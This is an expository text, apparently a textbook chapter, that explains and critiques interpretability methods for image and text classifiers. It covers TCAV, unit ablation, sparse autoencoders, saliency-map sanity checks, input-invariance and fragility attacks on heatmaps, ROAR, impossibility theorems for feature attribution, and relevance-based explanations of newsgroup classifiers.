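### Testing a concept with TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for measuring whether a concept chosen by the user affects a network's prediction of a class. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, and runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations in that layer.

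The boundary between the groups is a flat surface in the space of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to this surface and points towards the striped pictures. It usually involves many units, so the method does not need one unit that detects stripes by itself.

The next step measures how the zebra score changes when the activations move slightly in the direction of $v$. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations for photograph $x$ and $h$ calculates the zebra score from them, this directional derivative is

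$$s(x)=\nabla h\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v$$

For a layer with two units and $v=(0.8, 0.6)$, a zebra photograph with a gradient of $(2,-1)$ gives $1.6-0.6=1$, so moving towards "striped" raises the score. A second photograph with a gradient of $(0.5,-1)$ gives $0.4-0.6=-0.2$, so the same move lowers it. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's photographs for which the derivative is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X: s(x)>0\}|}{|X|}$$

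where $X$ is the set of zebra photographs. If the derivative is positive for 90 out of 100, the score is 0.9. The score ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that matters slightly in every photograph scores higher than one that matters greatly in half of them.

A high score can also arise by chance. Even two random sets of pictures produce a vector, and the gradients for different zebra photographs may be similar. Moving along a meaningless vector could then raise the network's zebra output for nearly all of the photographs or for almost none. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. In the layers where concepts passed the test, "striped" was always the most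 important.

The test does not show whether the vector represents what the user had in mind. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the CEOs in the example pictures wore suits or ties. If many of the example pictures for "striped" also showed grass, the vector could partly represent grass, and repeating the test with new random pictures would not reveal this.

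### What TCAV found and how people compared

Kim and colleagues found that the concept "red" mattered for fire engines and "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". They also confirmed an earlier finding that a network associated ping-pong balls with people of a particular race. For dumbbells, 30 pictures per concept were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested.

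TCAV was tested on four networks whose behaviour could be checked independently. The networks were trained on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different proportion of wrong captions for each network. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how far it relied on the picture itself. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched these differences.

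Fifty Mechanical Turk workers saw heatmaps for two of the networks, made with integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They got the right answer only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. No workers saw the TCAV scores, so the study did not compare how well people understood TCAV and heatmaps. TCAV also had the advantage that the researchers already knew which two concepts to test.

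Another test of TCAV used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy. For the most severe grade, the scores were high for the signs that doctors use. For mild disease, the score was fairly high for a type of lesion that indicates a more severe grade, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw this wanted the network to give the lesion less weight. Heatmaps could show that the network responded to a lesion, but not that it gave one type of lesion too much weight across a whole grade.

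### Removing units

A unit that responds to beds may still have no effect on the output. Ablation tests this directly by setting the unit's activation to zero for every image and measuring the change in the network's performance.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the important ones. They measured class selectivity as

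$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all the others. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class has a selectivity of 1.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mainly from the early layers, and there was no correlation in the later layers. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded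 that highly selective units might harm a network, and that studying them or synthesising images for them could be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance is the wrong measure for such units. When they removed a bed unit from an AlexNet that recognised 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent for youth hostels and 15 per cent for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 per cent. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

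For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit caused a drop of over 10 per cent in at least one class. Some of this may be chance, because each unit is judged by its largest change across 365 classes. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, using the same kind of rotation as in the dissection study, and found that removing single units did more damage to particular classes.

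They agreed with Morcos and colleagues that removing more selective units had less effect on overall accuracy, but found that it did more damage to the class each unit affected most. They also used a unit's selectivity for each class to predict which of the 365 classes its removal would damage most, and were right for 38 per cent of units. If removing a unit damages the class its label suggests, that is much stronger evidence for the label than a set of matching pictures.

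The two papers' results are compatible for networks with hundreds of classes, where damage to a few classes barely affects average accuracy. This explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, where a loss of 20 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by two points. Zhou and colleagues did not test networks with so few classes. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for whole classes and said they did not know whether their results would apply to features. A bed is a feature of several scene classes, so the bed unit is closer to the case they left open.

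*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that, within one network, some units were important for most classes, others for specific classes and some for none. Groups of units also matter more than single ones. In the scene network, removing the ten units most important for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 per cent on average, while removing ten random units had a negligible effect.

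### From units to sparse features

The unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars is difficult for any method that labels units one at a time. TCAV can find a direction for "cat" that involves many units, but only if someone thinks of testing cats. Sparse autoencoders look for such directions without a list of concepts. They are small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features:

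$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wa+b),\qquad \min_{W,b,D}\;\|a-Dz\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $z$ measures how strongly each feature is present, and each column of $D$ is one feature's direction in activation space. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding $a$. The second adds up the values in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. There are usually many more features than units, so cats and cars can have separate features even if both activate the same unit.

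Researchers developed this approach largely on language models. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* describes many of the resulting directions as highly interpretable and sets out to measure how they compare with the alternatives, because an impression from a few examples is not enough. Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on vision models too, and the features can be tested in the same ways as the units in the scene network. The images that activate a feature most can suggest a name for it, but they may hide its weaker responses to other things. Ablation can show whether the feature affects the output, although part of any effect may come from the autoencoder's errors in rebuilding the activations.

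## Networks with randomised weights: testing the explanation methods

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the methods that produce heatmaps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned, and then computed the heatmaps again. If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, it should change.

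One of the networks tested estimated children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided backpropagation produced virtually the same picture of an X-ray with random weights as with the trained ones. A doctor could easily have taken that picture as evidence of how the trained network judged age.

### Randomising the weights

The main experiments used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights one block of layers at a time, starting at the output, and had randomised all of Inception after 17 steps. They called this cascading randomisation. In a second version, they randomised a single layer at a time and left the others as trained. They compared each new heatmap with the original using four measures.

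| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation with signs | The order of the pixels from most negative to most positive |
| Rank correlation without signs | The order of the pixels by size of attribution |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Local patterns of light and dark |
| Correlation of gradient histograms (HOG) | The direction of edges in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels |

To check that high similarity scores were meaningful, they also compared real heatmaps with random noise. For the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on every measure.

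Randomising the network's weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps but not the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps, however much of the network was random. This makes the user studies in the captioning case harder to interpret, because people did best with Guided Grad-CAM pictures.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird was still visible in the heatmaps after several blocks of Inception had been randomised. The rank correlation with the original heatmaps also stayed high when signs were ignored, but when signs were included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the input, so a black pixel gets zero whatever the network does. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1. A trained network might give attributions of 0, 0, 2 and −3, and a random one 0, 0, −1 and 4. The signs are reversed, but heatmaps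 that show only the size of each attribution, as many published ones do, would highlight the same two pixels for both networks.

In the other main test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, because it has learned no connection between images and labels that holds beyond the training set. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of a properly trained network. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit. The integrated gradients maps again kept the outline of the digit, but the signs of their values changed.

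### Why guided backpropagation resembles an edge detector

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some heatmaps. They traced the resemblance to convolution. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right turns a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, so after rectification only the unit at the edge is active. If the network's output is the sum of these units, its gradient is −1 and 1 at the two pixels on either side of the edge and 0 elsewhere. A random filter gives a less tidy result, but the gradient still tends to change where the pattern of active units changes, which happens at edges.

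This explains why edges appear, but not why guided backpropagation shows them much more cleanly than the plain gradient. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a simple random convolutional network with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, regardless of the class being explained.

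In a small example, a network with eight filters receives a patch of two pixels with the values $(1,0)$. The filters are two copies each of $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The layer above gives one copy in each pair a weight of 1 and the other a weight of −1. Only the copies of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ respond positively to the patch.

| Method | Filters that contribute | Result |
|---|---|---|
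| Plain gradient | Active filters, with both weights | $(0,0)$ |
| Deconvolution | All filters, with positive weights only | $(0,0)$ |
| Guided backpropagation | Active filters, with positive weights only | $(2,0)$ |

Guided backpropagation returns a brighter copy of the patch. A filter is active only if its dot product with the patch is positive, and dropping the negative weights stops the active filters from cancelling out. With random weights the cancellation is not exact, so the other two methods return noise instead of zeros. Nie and colleagues estimated that an accurate reconstruction needs at most on the order of a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. The filters must be small for this to work. A network whose hidden units each took a whole picture of 64 by 64 pixels as input gave a worse reconstruction with 70,000 units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

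Max pooling makes deconvolution behave much like guided backpropagation, because each maximum usually comes from an active unit. This fits the 2014 finding by Springenberg and colleagues that deconvolution produced nothing recognisable in their network without pooling.

Trained filters in the first layer respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges disappear and the reconstruction is only partial. The surviving patches are almost the same for every class. Nie and colleagues checked this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by computing heatmaps for two randomly chosen classes and measuring the difference between them. The difference was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the VGG-16 network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The alteration changed the gradient map considerably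 but barely affected the other two.

Relevance propagation with the $z^+$ rule can also be insensitive to the upper layers, for a different reason. Under this rule each unit passes its relevance down in positive shares that add up to 1. Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first unit below and 30 per cent to the second, while the second passes 40 and 60 per cent. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the first unit's share after one, two and three layers is 70, 61 and 58.3 per cent. If it all starts at the second unit, the first unit's share is 40, 52 and 55.6 per cent, so after three layers the two results differ by only 2.7 points. Repeated mixing tends to have the same effect in real networks, whose layers have many more units with varied shares, so the heatmap may depend mostly on the lower layers.

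### How far the result depends on the test

Integrated gradients pass the randomisation test if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions, but look doubtful if it ignores them. Grad-CAM's result also depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues count it among the methods that pass, but by structural similarity its maps stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, and two smooth maps may be similar in structure even if they highlight different places.

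The order of randomisation also matters, because the cascading test leaves the early filters trained until near the end. The feature maps of a half-random network may therefore still respond to the bird and not to the sky, and a faithful heatmap of that network could reasonably still highlight the bird. When Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the bottom upwards, guided backpropagation removed more of the background with each convolutional layer. Once all of these layers had trained weights, it made almost no difference whether the fully connected layers above them were trained or random. The influence of the lower layers doesn't explain why guided backpropagation also failed when the whole network was random, but it makes a partial change in another method's heatmaps harder to interpret.

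*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises the further problem that the result depends on the images and the task. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, heatmaps from a trained and a random network may be similar only because there is nothing else to highlight. Its experiments therefore use images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and train one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. This version of the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

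The two findings about guided backpropagation are compatible. Nie and colleagues compared classes within one network, where every class shares the same filters. The 2021 paper compared networks trained for different tasks, whose filters had presumably learned to ignore different objects. Guided backpropagation can therefore show roughly what a network's filters respond to, but it reveals little about why the network chose one class over another.

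Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a transformer-based image classifier, and reports low similarity after randomisation. The similarity was higher by ordinary (Pearson) correlation than by rank correlation, so the result again depends on the measure. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That inference is too strong, because a method that turned the weights into random-looking dots would also pass, as its dots would change with the weights. The test can rule out a method for some purposes, but it cannot show that a heatmap is right.

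### Adding a constant to the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the input and adjusted the network so that its output stayed the same. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and it reached 98.3 per cent accuracy. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and corrected the biases in the first layer. If $m$ is the constant added to the input and $w$ holds a unit's weights, the new bias is

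$$b_2=b_1-w^{\top}m$$

and the unit's sum is exactly what it was before. A unit with a weight of 2, a bias of 0 and an input of 0.5 has a sum of 1. After the shift the input is −0.5 and the bias is 2, so the sum is still 1. Gradient times input, however, goes from 1 to −1.

The two networks use the same weights and give the same answers, so Kindermans and colleagues argued that their heatmaps should match, a requirement they called input invariance. The gradient and guided backpropagation passed. Gradient times input failed, and so did relevance propagation with the plain rule. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zeros but passed when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, because that value shifted along with the images. SmoothGrad passed or failed depending on the method it smoothed.

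Next they added a pattern instead of a single number, chosen so that the heatmap would show a hand-drawn cat. They limited the pattern to values between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline all included the cat in their explanations of the digit. PatternAttribution, which works out a reference point for each unit from variation in the training data, was not affected.

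For integrated gradients, the problem is more with the baseline than with the method. The formula uses the difference between the input and the baseline, so adding the same pattern to both would leave the attributions unchanged. A baseline of zeros represents black only if the images store black as zero. Kindermans and colleagues found that normalising the data to counter the shift would also let many of the methods pass the test, but warned that it would not counter every transformation. A user who knows how the images were prepared can avoid the problem, but an outside auditor may not know. Anyone would notice a cat in a heatmap of a digit, but a similar manipulation in a sound recording would be much harder to detect.

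Guided backpropagation easily passes this test, although it fails the randomisation test. An image made without using the network would also pass.

### Small changes that move the heatmap

Earlier work had shown that imperceptible changes to an image can alter a network's prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes that would alter the heatmap and leave the prediction alone. If $I(x)$ is the heatmap of image $x$, $D$ measures the difference between two heatmaps and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change, they searched for

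$$\max_{\delta}\;D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

with the predicted class held fixed. They could not search a rectified network directly, because its gradient is constant within each linear region and gives no hint of which way to move. They replaced the rectification with a smooth curve during the search, then applied the altered images to the original network.

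They attacked the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. The attacks changed the heatmaps greatly without significantly changing the network's confidence. In one example, the heatmap's focus moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack. Random noise also changed the heatmaps. With all three methods, randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8 left less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the top 1,000.

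This last figure exaggerates the effect of noise on what a person would see. Neighbouring pixels often have similar attributions, so a small change can alter their ranking without changing the overall picture. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially change the maps' general shape, although their targeted attacks did.

This can happen without any error in the method. Suppose a function outputs the larger of its two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The output is 1.00 at both $(1.00, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1.00)$, but the gradient is $(1,0)$ at the first point and $(0,1)$ at the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero change in the same way. Shapley values barely change, from $(0.505, 0.495)$ to $(0.495, 0.505)$.

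Heatmaps are more fragile for large images because many tiny changes add up. In the simplest case that Ghorbani and colleagues analysed, the relative change in the heatmap is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are all the same size and the weight vector has length 1, this sum is the square root of the number of inputs, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values and 388 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528. CIFAR-10 heatmaps were also more robust than ImageNet heatmaps in their experiments.

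Ghorbani and colleagues said that their attacks don't break the explanation methods. The gradient correctly describes the network at both the original and the altered image, and the network itself behaves differently at the two. This is a fair defence of the gradient as a measurement, but a doctor choosing where to take a biopsy needs an explanation that would be the same for a practically identical scan.

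### Removing pixels and retraining

The tests so far check whether a heatmap changes or stays the same when it should. Pixel flipping directly checks whether the highlighted pixels matter, but the network's score may fall because the altered images look unnatural. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) dealt with this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by training a new network on the altered images. Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

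The procedure ranks the pixels in every training and test image and replaces a fixed share of the highest-ranked ones with the average colour. A new network of the same design, starting with random weights, is then trained on these images. If its accuracy is low, the removed pixels held information that the network could not find elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels and trained each network five times. They used ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs.

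When 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were removed at random, the original network classified only 0.5 per cent of the images correctly. A network retrained on such images classified 63.53 per cent correctly, compared with 76.68 per cent for intact photographs. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unlike those it was trained on.

The table shows accuracy after retraining with 90 per cent of the pixels removed. Lower is better for the heatmap.

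| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 69.77% | 82.90% | 64.54% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared with the gradient | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
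| VarGrad with the gradient | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

The three basic methods generally did worse than choosing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues state that this held at every level of removal, but their figures show guided backpropagation slightly ahead of random on all three collections when 10 per cent of the pixels were removed. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 72.29 per cent with guided backpropagation and 72.65 per cent with random removal.

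SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than anything else, partly because they ignore signs. The basic methods ranked pixels with large negative values as the least important, and squaring the values was enough to make these methods slightly better than random. Hooker and colleagues did not know why the rest of the improvement was so large, but they noticed that the pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad covered whole objects, while those ranked highest by the other methods were scattered over the image.

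Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, so the test may favour smooth heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gives some direct evidence of this on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's heatmaps made it perform as well as Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Grad-CAM did well and integrated gradients poorly. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps in ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD, and advises more caution in using them to rank methods.

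Another risk is that the new network can learn from the positions of the removed pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. For example, if exactly the pixels showing a bird are removed, the gap still has the bird's shape.

A deeper problem with ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, not the one the heatmap explains. The Fisher classifier in the horse case relied on a copyright tag, so a faithful heatmap would highlight the tag. But a new classifier trained without tags could use the hurdles or the horses and lose little accuracy, and ROAR would then give the faithful heatmap a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant evidence has been removed, and they removed pixels at several levels to allow for this. Removing more pixels helps only if the heatmap ranks the other evidence next,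 which a faithful heatmap of this classifier need not do. ROAR is better at measuring how much information the removed pixels held than what the original network used.

### Cues planted in advance

Planting a cue avoids much of this uncertainty if the researchers confirm that the network uses it. The heatmaps passed a simple version of this test on the images with a shape and a digit, and they also succeeded with the coloured squares in the tissue slides. These tests show that a heatmap can contain the right information when researchers know what to look for.

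A person who doesn't already know what a network relies on may not be able to tell from an explanation. The explanations in the husky study drew many students' attention to the snow, but the workers in the TCAV study did little better than guessing when they judged from heatmaps whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, even though the question named both.

How easily a heatmap reveals a cue probably depends more on the cue's size and shape than on whether someone planted it. Snow forms a region that people can recognise and name. A heatmap may highlight an object as well as a caption, and the traces of a hospital's scanner are spread over the whole X-ray. Heatmaps can also reveal a cue that nobody suspects, as they did with the padded margins of the aeroplane photographs, but inspecting them one by one is an unreliable way to find it.

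### An impossibility result

All of these tests leave open the possibility that a better method, or a better reader, would do well. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a family of methods is not guaranteed to do better than guessing at how a model's output changes when one feature moves a little from its present value. Examples include whether a higher income would help a loan application, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

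The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

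The problem appears even with a single feature. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, completeness requires the feature's attribution to be $f(2)-f(0)$.

| Function | Attribution at $x=2$ | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises from 0 to 1 at $x=1$, then stays level | 1 | No change |
| Rises from 0 to 2 at $x=1$, then falls to 1 at $x=2$ and continues down | 1 | Output falls |

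An attribution of 1 is consistent with all three functions. The second function is the levelled-off unit from the medical case, where integrated gradients gave a sensible answer and the gradient gave zero. Integrated gradients could give that answer because of completeness, but for the same reason the answer is useless for predicting the effect of a small change.

Bilodeau and colleagues extended this argument to models with many features. They treated the user as someone running a statistical test to decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "rising" and "falling", from the attributions alone. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first description and sensitivity the probability of correctly accepting the second, each for the worst model that fits. They proved that

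$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss has a value of 0.5 for each, so it already reaches this limit.

The result requires that the feature vary continuously, that the baseline include values outside the small range in question, and that the set of possible models contain piecewise linear functions like those in the table. Networks of rectified units easily meet the last condition. A set containing only linear models does not, and most methods explain linear models correctly.

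The guarantee concerns worst-case functions, which training might rarely produce. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a family of simple polynomials, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, varied single features by up to 10 per cent of their range and compared the real effects with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on tabular data, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

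The image result is limited evidence against heatmaps because the features were single pixels. Changing one pixel in a photograph usually has a tiny effect on the output, and heatmaps aren't normally used to predict it. They are used to find larger features, such as a copyright tag that covers hundreds of pixels. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the image experiment did not test them.

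*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) claims a more pessimistic result than the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which relies on functions with many pieces. It shows that attributions to separate features can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed in such cases, which gives some support for explaining images by region.

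Neither result makes integrated gradients or SHAP wrong as a way to divide up the difference from a baseline. The gradient also remains reliable for small enough changes, because it measures their effect. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Trying 20 values for each of the 150,528 numbers in a typical photograph would take about three million evaluations, but trying 20 for each of 50 regions would take only 1,000. The user then has to decide how to alter a region without making the photograph unnatural, which is the problem retraining was supposed to solve.

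## Newsgroup posts and reviews: explaining text classifiers

Explaining a photograph by its regions requires first dividing it up. Text is already divided into words, and a single highlighted word can be informative in a way that a single highlighted pixel can't.

A network cannot calculate with words, however, so it first replaces each word with a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. An attribution method then produces 300 values for every word. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, simply add them up:

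$$R_t=\sum_i R_{i,t}$$

Here $R_{i,t}$ is the relevance of number $i$ in the vector of word $t$. If a word's vector had only three numbers, with relevances of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the word's relevance would be their sum, 0.4. The heatmap is the text itself, with words that count towards the class in red and words that count against it in blue. Gradient sensitivity adds up squared gradients, which are never negative, so it cannot mark a word as evidence against a class.

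### Two classifiers with nearly equal accuracy

The 20 Newsgroups collection contains posts to twenty online discussion groups, on subjects such as space, medicine and computer graphics. Arras and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a support vector machine (SVM) on 11,314 posts and tested them on 7,532 posts from a different period. The network had 800 filters, each covering two neighbouring words. It kept only each filter's highest response over a post and calculated the class scores from these 800 numbers. The SVM was a linear classifier based on word counts, with a vocabulary of 70,631 words and more weight given to words that occur in few posts. The network classified 80.19 per cent of the test posts correctly and the SVM 80.10 per cent.

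Relevance propagation showed that the SVM and the neural network relied on different words. For a post about sickness in space, the SVM treated "the", "is" and "of" as important for or against the class "medicine", and counted "sickness", "mental" and "distress" as evidence against it. The network's heatmap highlighted fewer words, most of them obviously related to the subject. The word "weightlessness" did not occur in the training posts, and the SVM ignored it. The network used it as evidence for "space" because its vector resembled those of words that did occur.

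Arras and colleagues also listed the 20 words with the highest relevance for a class over the whole test set. The SVM's list for "space" included "pat", "henry" and "nicho". In the training posts, 79.1 per cent of the 201 occurrences of "henry" were in the space group, and "nicho" occurred in nine posts, all about space. These names are spurious cues, like the copyright tag in the horse photographs. They probably worked on the test posts because some of the same people were still writing to the group. The network's list contained words related to space. Its word vectors came from separate, unlabelled text, and the vector for "henry" is probably close to those of other first names, which would make it hard for the network to link the name to one contributor.

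Arras and colleagues concluded that the network was better at identifying relevant words, and acknowledged that this judgment was subjective. The heatmaps show something that the two accuracy figures don't. But highlighting sensible words only makes a heatmap plausible, so its faithfulness to the classifier had to be tested separately.

### Deleting words

Word deletion is the text equivalent of pixel flipping. Arras and colleagues deleted up to 50 words from each of the 4,963 test posts that had at least 100 words, by setting the word vectors to zero. They ran three versions of the test.

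| Posts | Words deleted first | Effect of a good ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | Most relevant to the true class | Accuracy falls quickly |
| Wrongly classified | Least relevant to the true class | Accuracy rises quickly |
| Wrongly classified | Most relevant to the predicted class | Accuracy rises quickly |

Relevance propagation had a larger effect than gradient sensitivity or random deletion in all three versions. In the second version, gradient sensitivity did worse than random deletion. This is expected because gradient sensitivity has no negative values, so the words it ranks lowest have almost no influence on the score. The other two versions are therefore fairer comparisons.

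The two methods often agreed on the most important word. For the network, they chose the same top word in 81.9 per cent of 1,165 posts, but the same top four words in only 4.0 per cent.

A post with 50 blanks is unnatural, like a photograph with grey squares. The objection is somewhat weaker for the posts, because words without a known vector had also appeared as zeros during training.

### Document vectors built from relevance

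Arras and colleagues also used relevance to summarise each post as a single vector. They multiplied every number in a word's vector by its own relevance, then added up the results for all the words:

$$d_i=\sum_t R_{i,t}\,x_{i,t}$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is number $i$ in the vector of word $t$. To test the summaries, they classified half of the posts by the labels of the most similar summaries in the other half. They called the resulting accuracy the model's "explanatory power".

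| Weights for the network's word vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Relevance of each number | 80.8% |
| Squared gradient of each number | 79.9% |
| Relevance of each whole word | 78.5% |
| Rarity of each word | 68.2% |
| Equal weights | 62.1% |

Summaries built from the SVM's word relevances scored 79.8 per cent. The one-point difference from the network's score was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

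The term "explanatory power" overstates what the test measures. The relevances came from the class each model had predicted, so a summary made of words that support "space" largely repeats that prediction. The best result is unsurprisingly close to the network's own accuracy of 80.19 per cent. The test shows that relevance picks out words typical of the predicted class, but a model that relied on contributors' names could also do well on it.

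### Atheism, Christianity and message headers

Arras and colleagues had removed the headers from the posts, but Ribeiro and colleagues kept them when they trained an SVM to distinguish posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The SVM classified 94 per cent of the held-out posts correctly, but LIME, the method from the husky study, attributed the SVM's predictions to header words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

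To measure how much this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. They compared the original classifier with one trained after they removed many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Newsgroup test posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Misleading words removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier was only a little better than guessing on the web pages, yet anyone who compared the newsgroup results would have chosen it. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with no training in machine learning were good at choosing the better classifier after they saw explanations for six posts.

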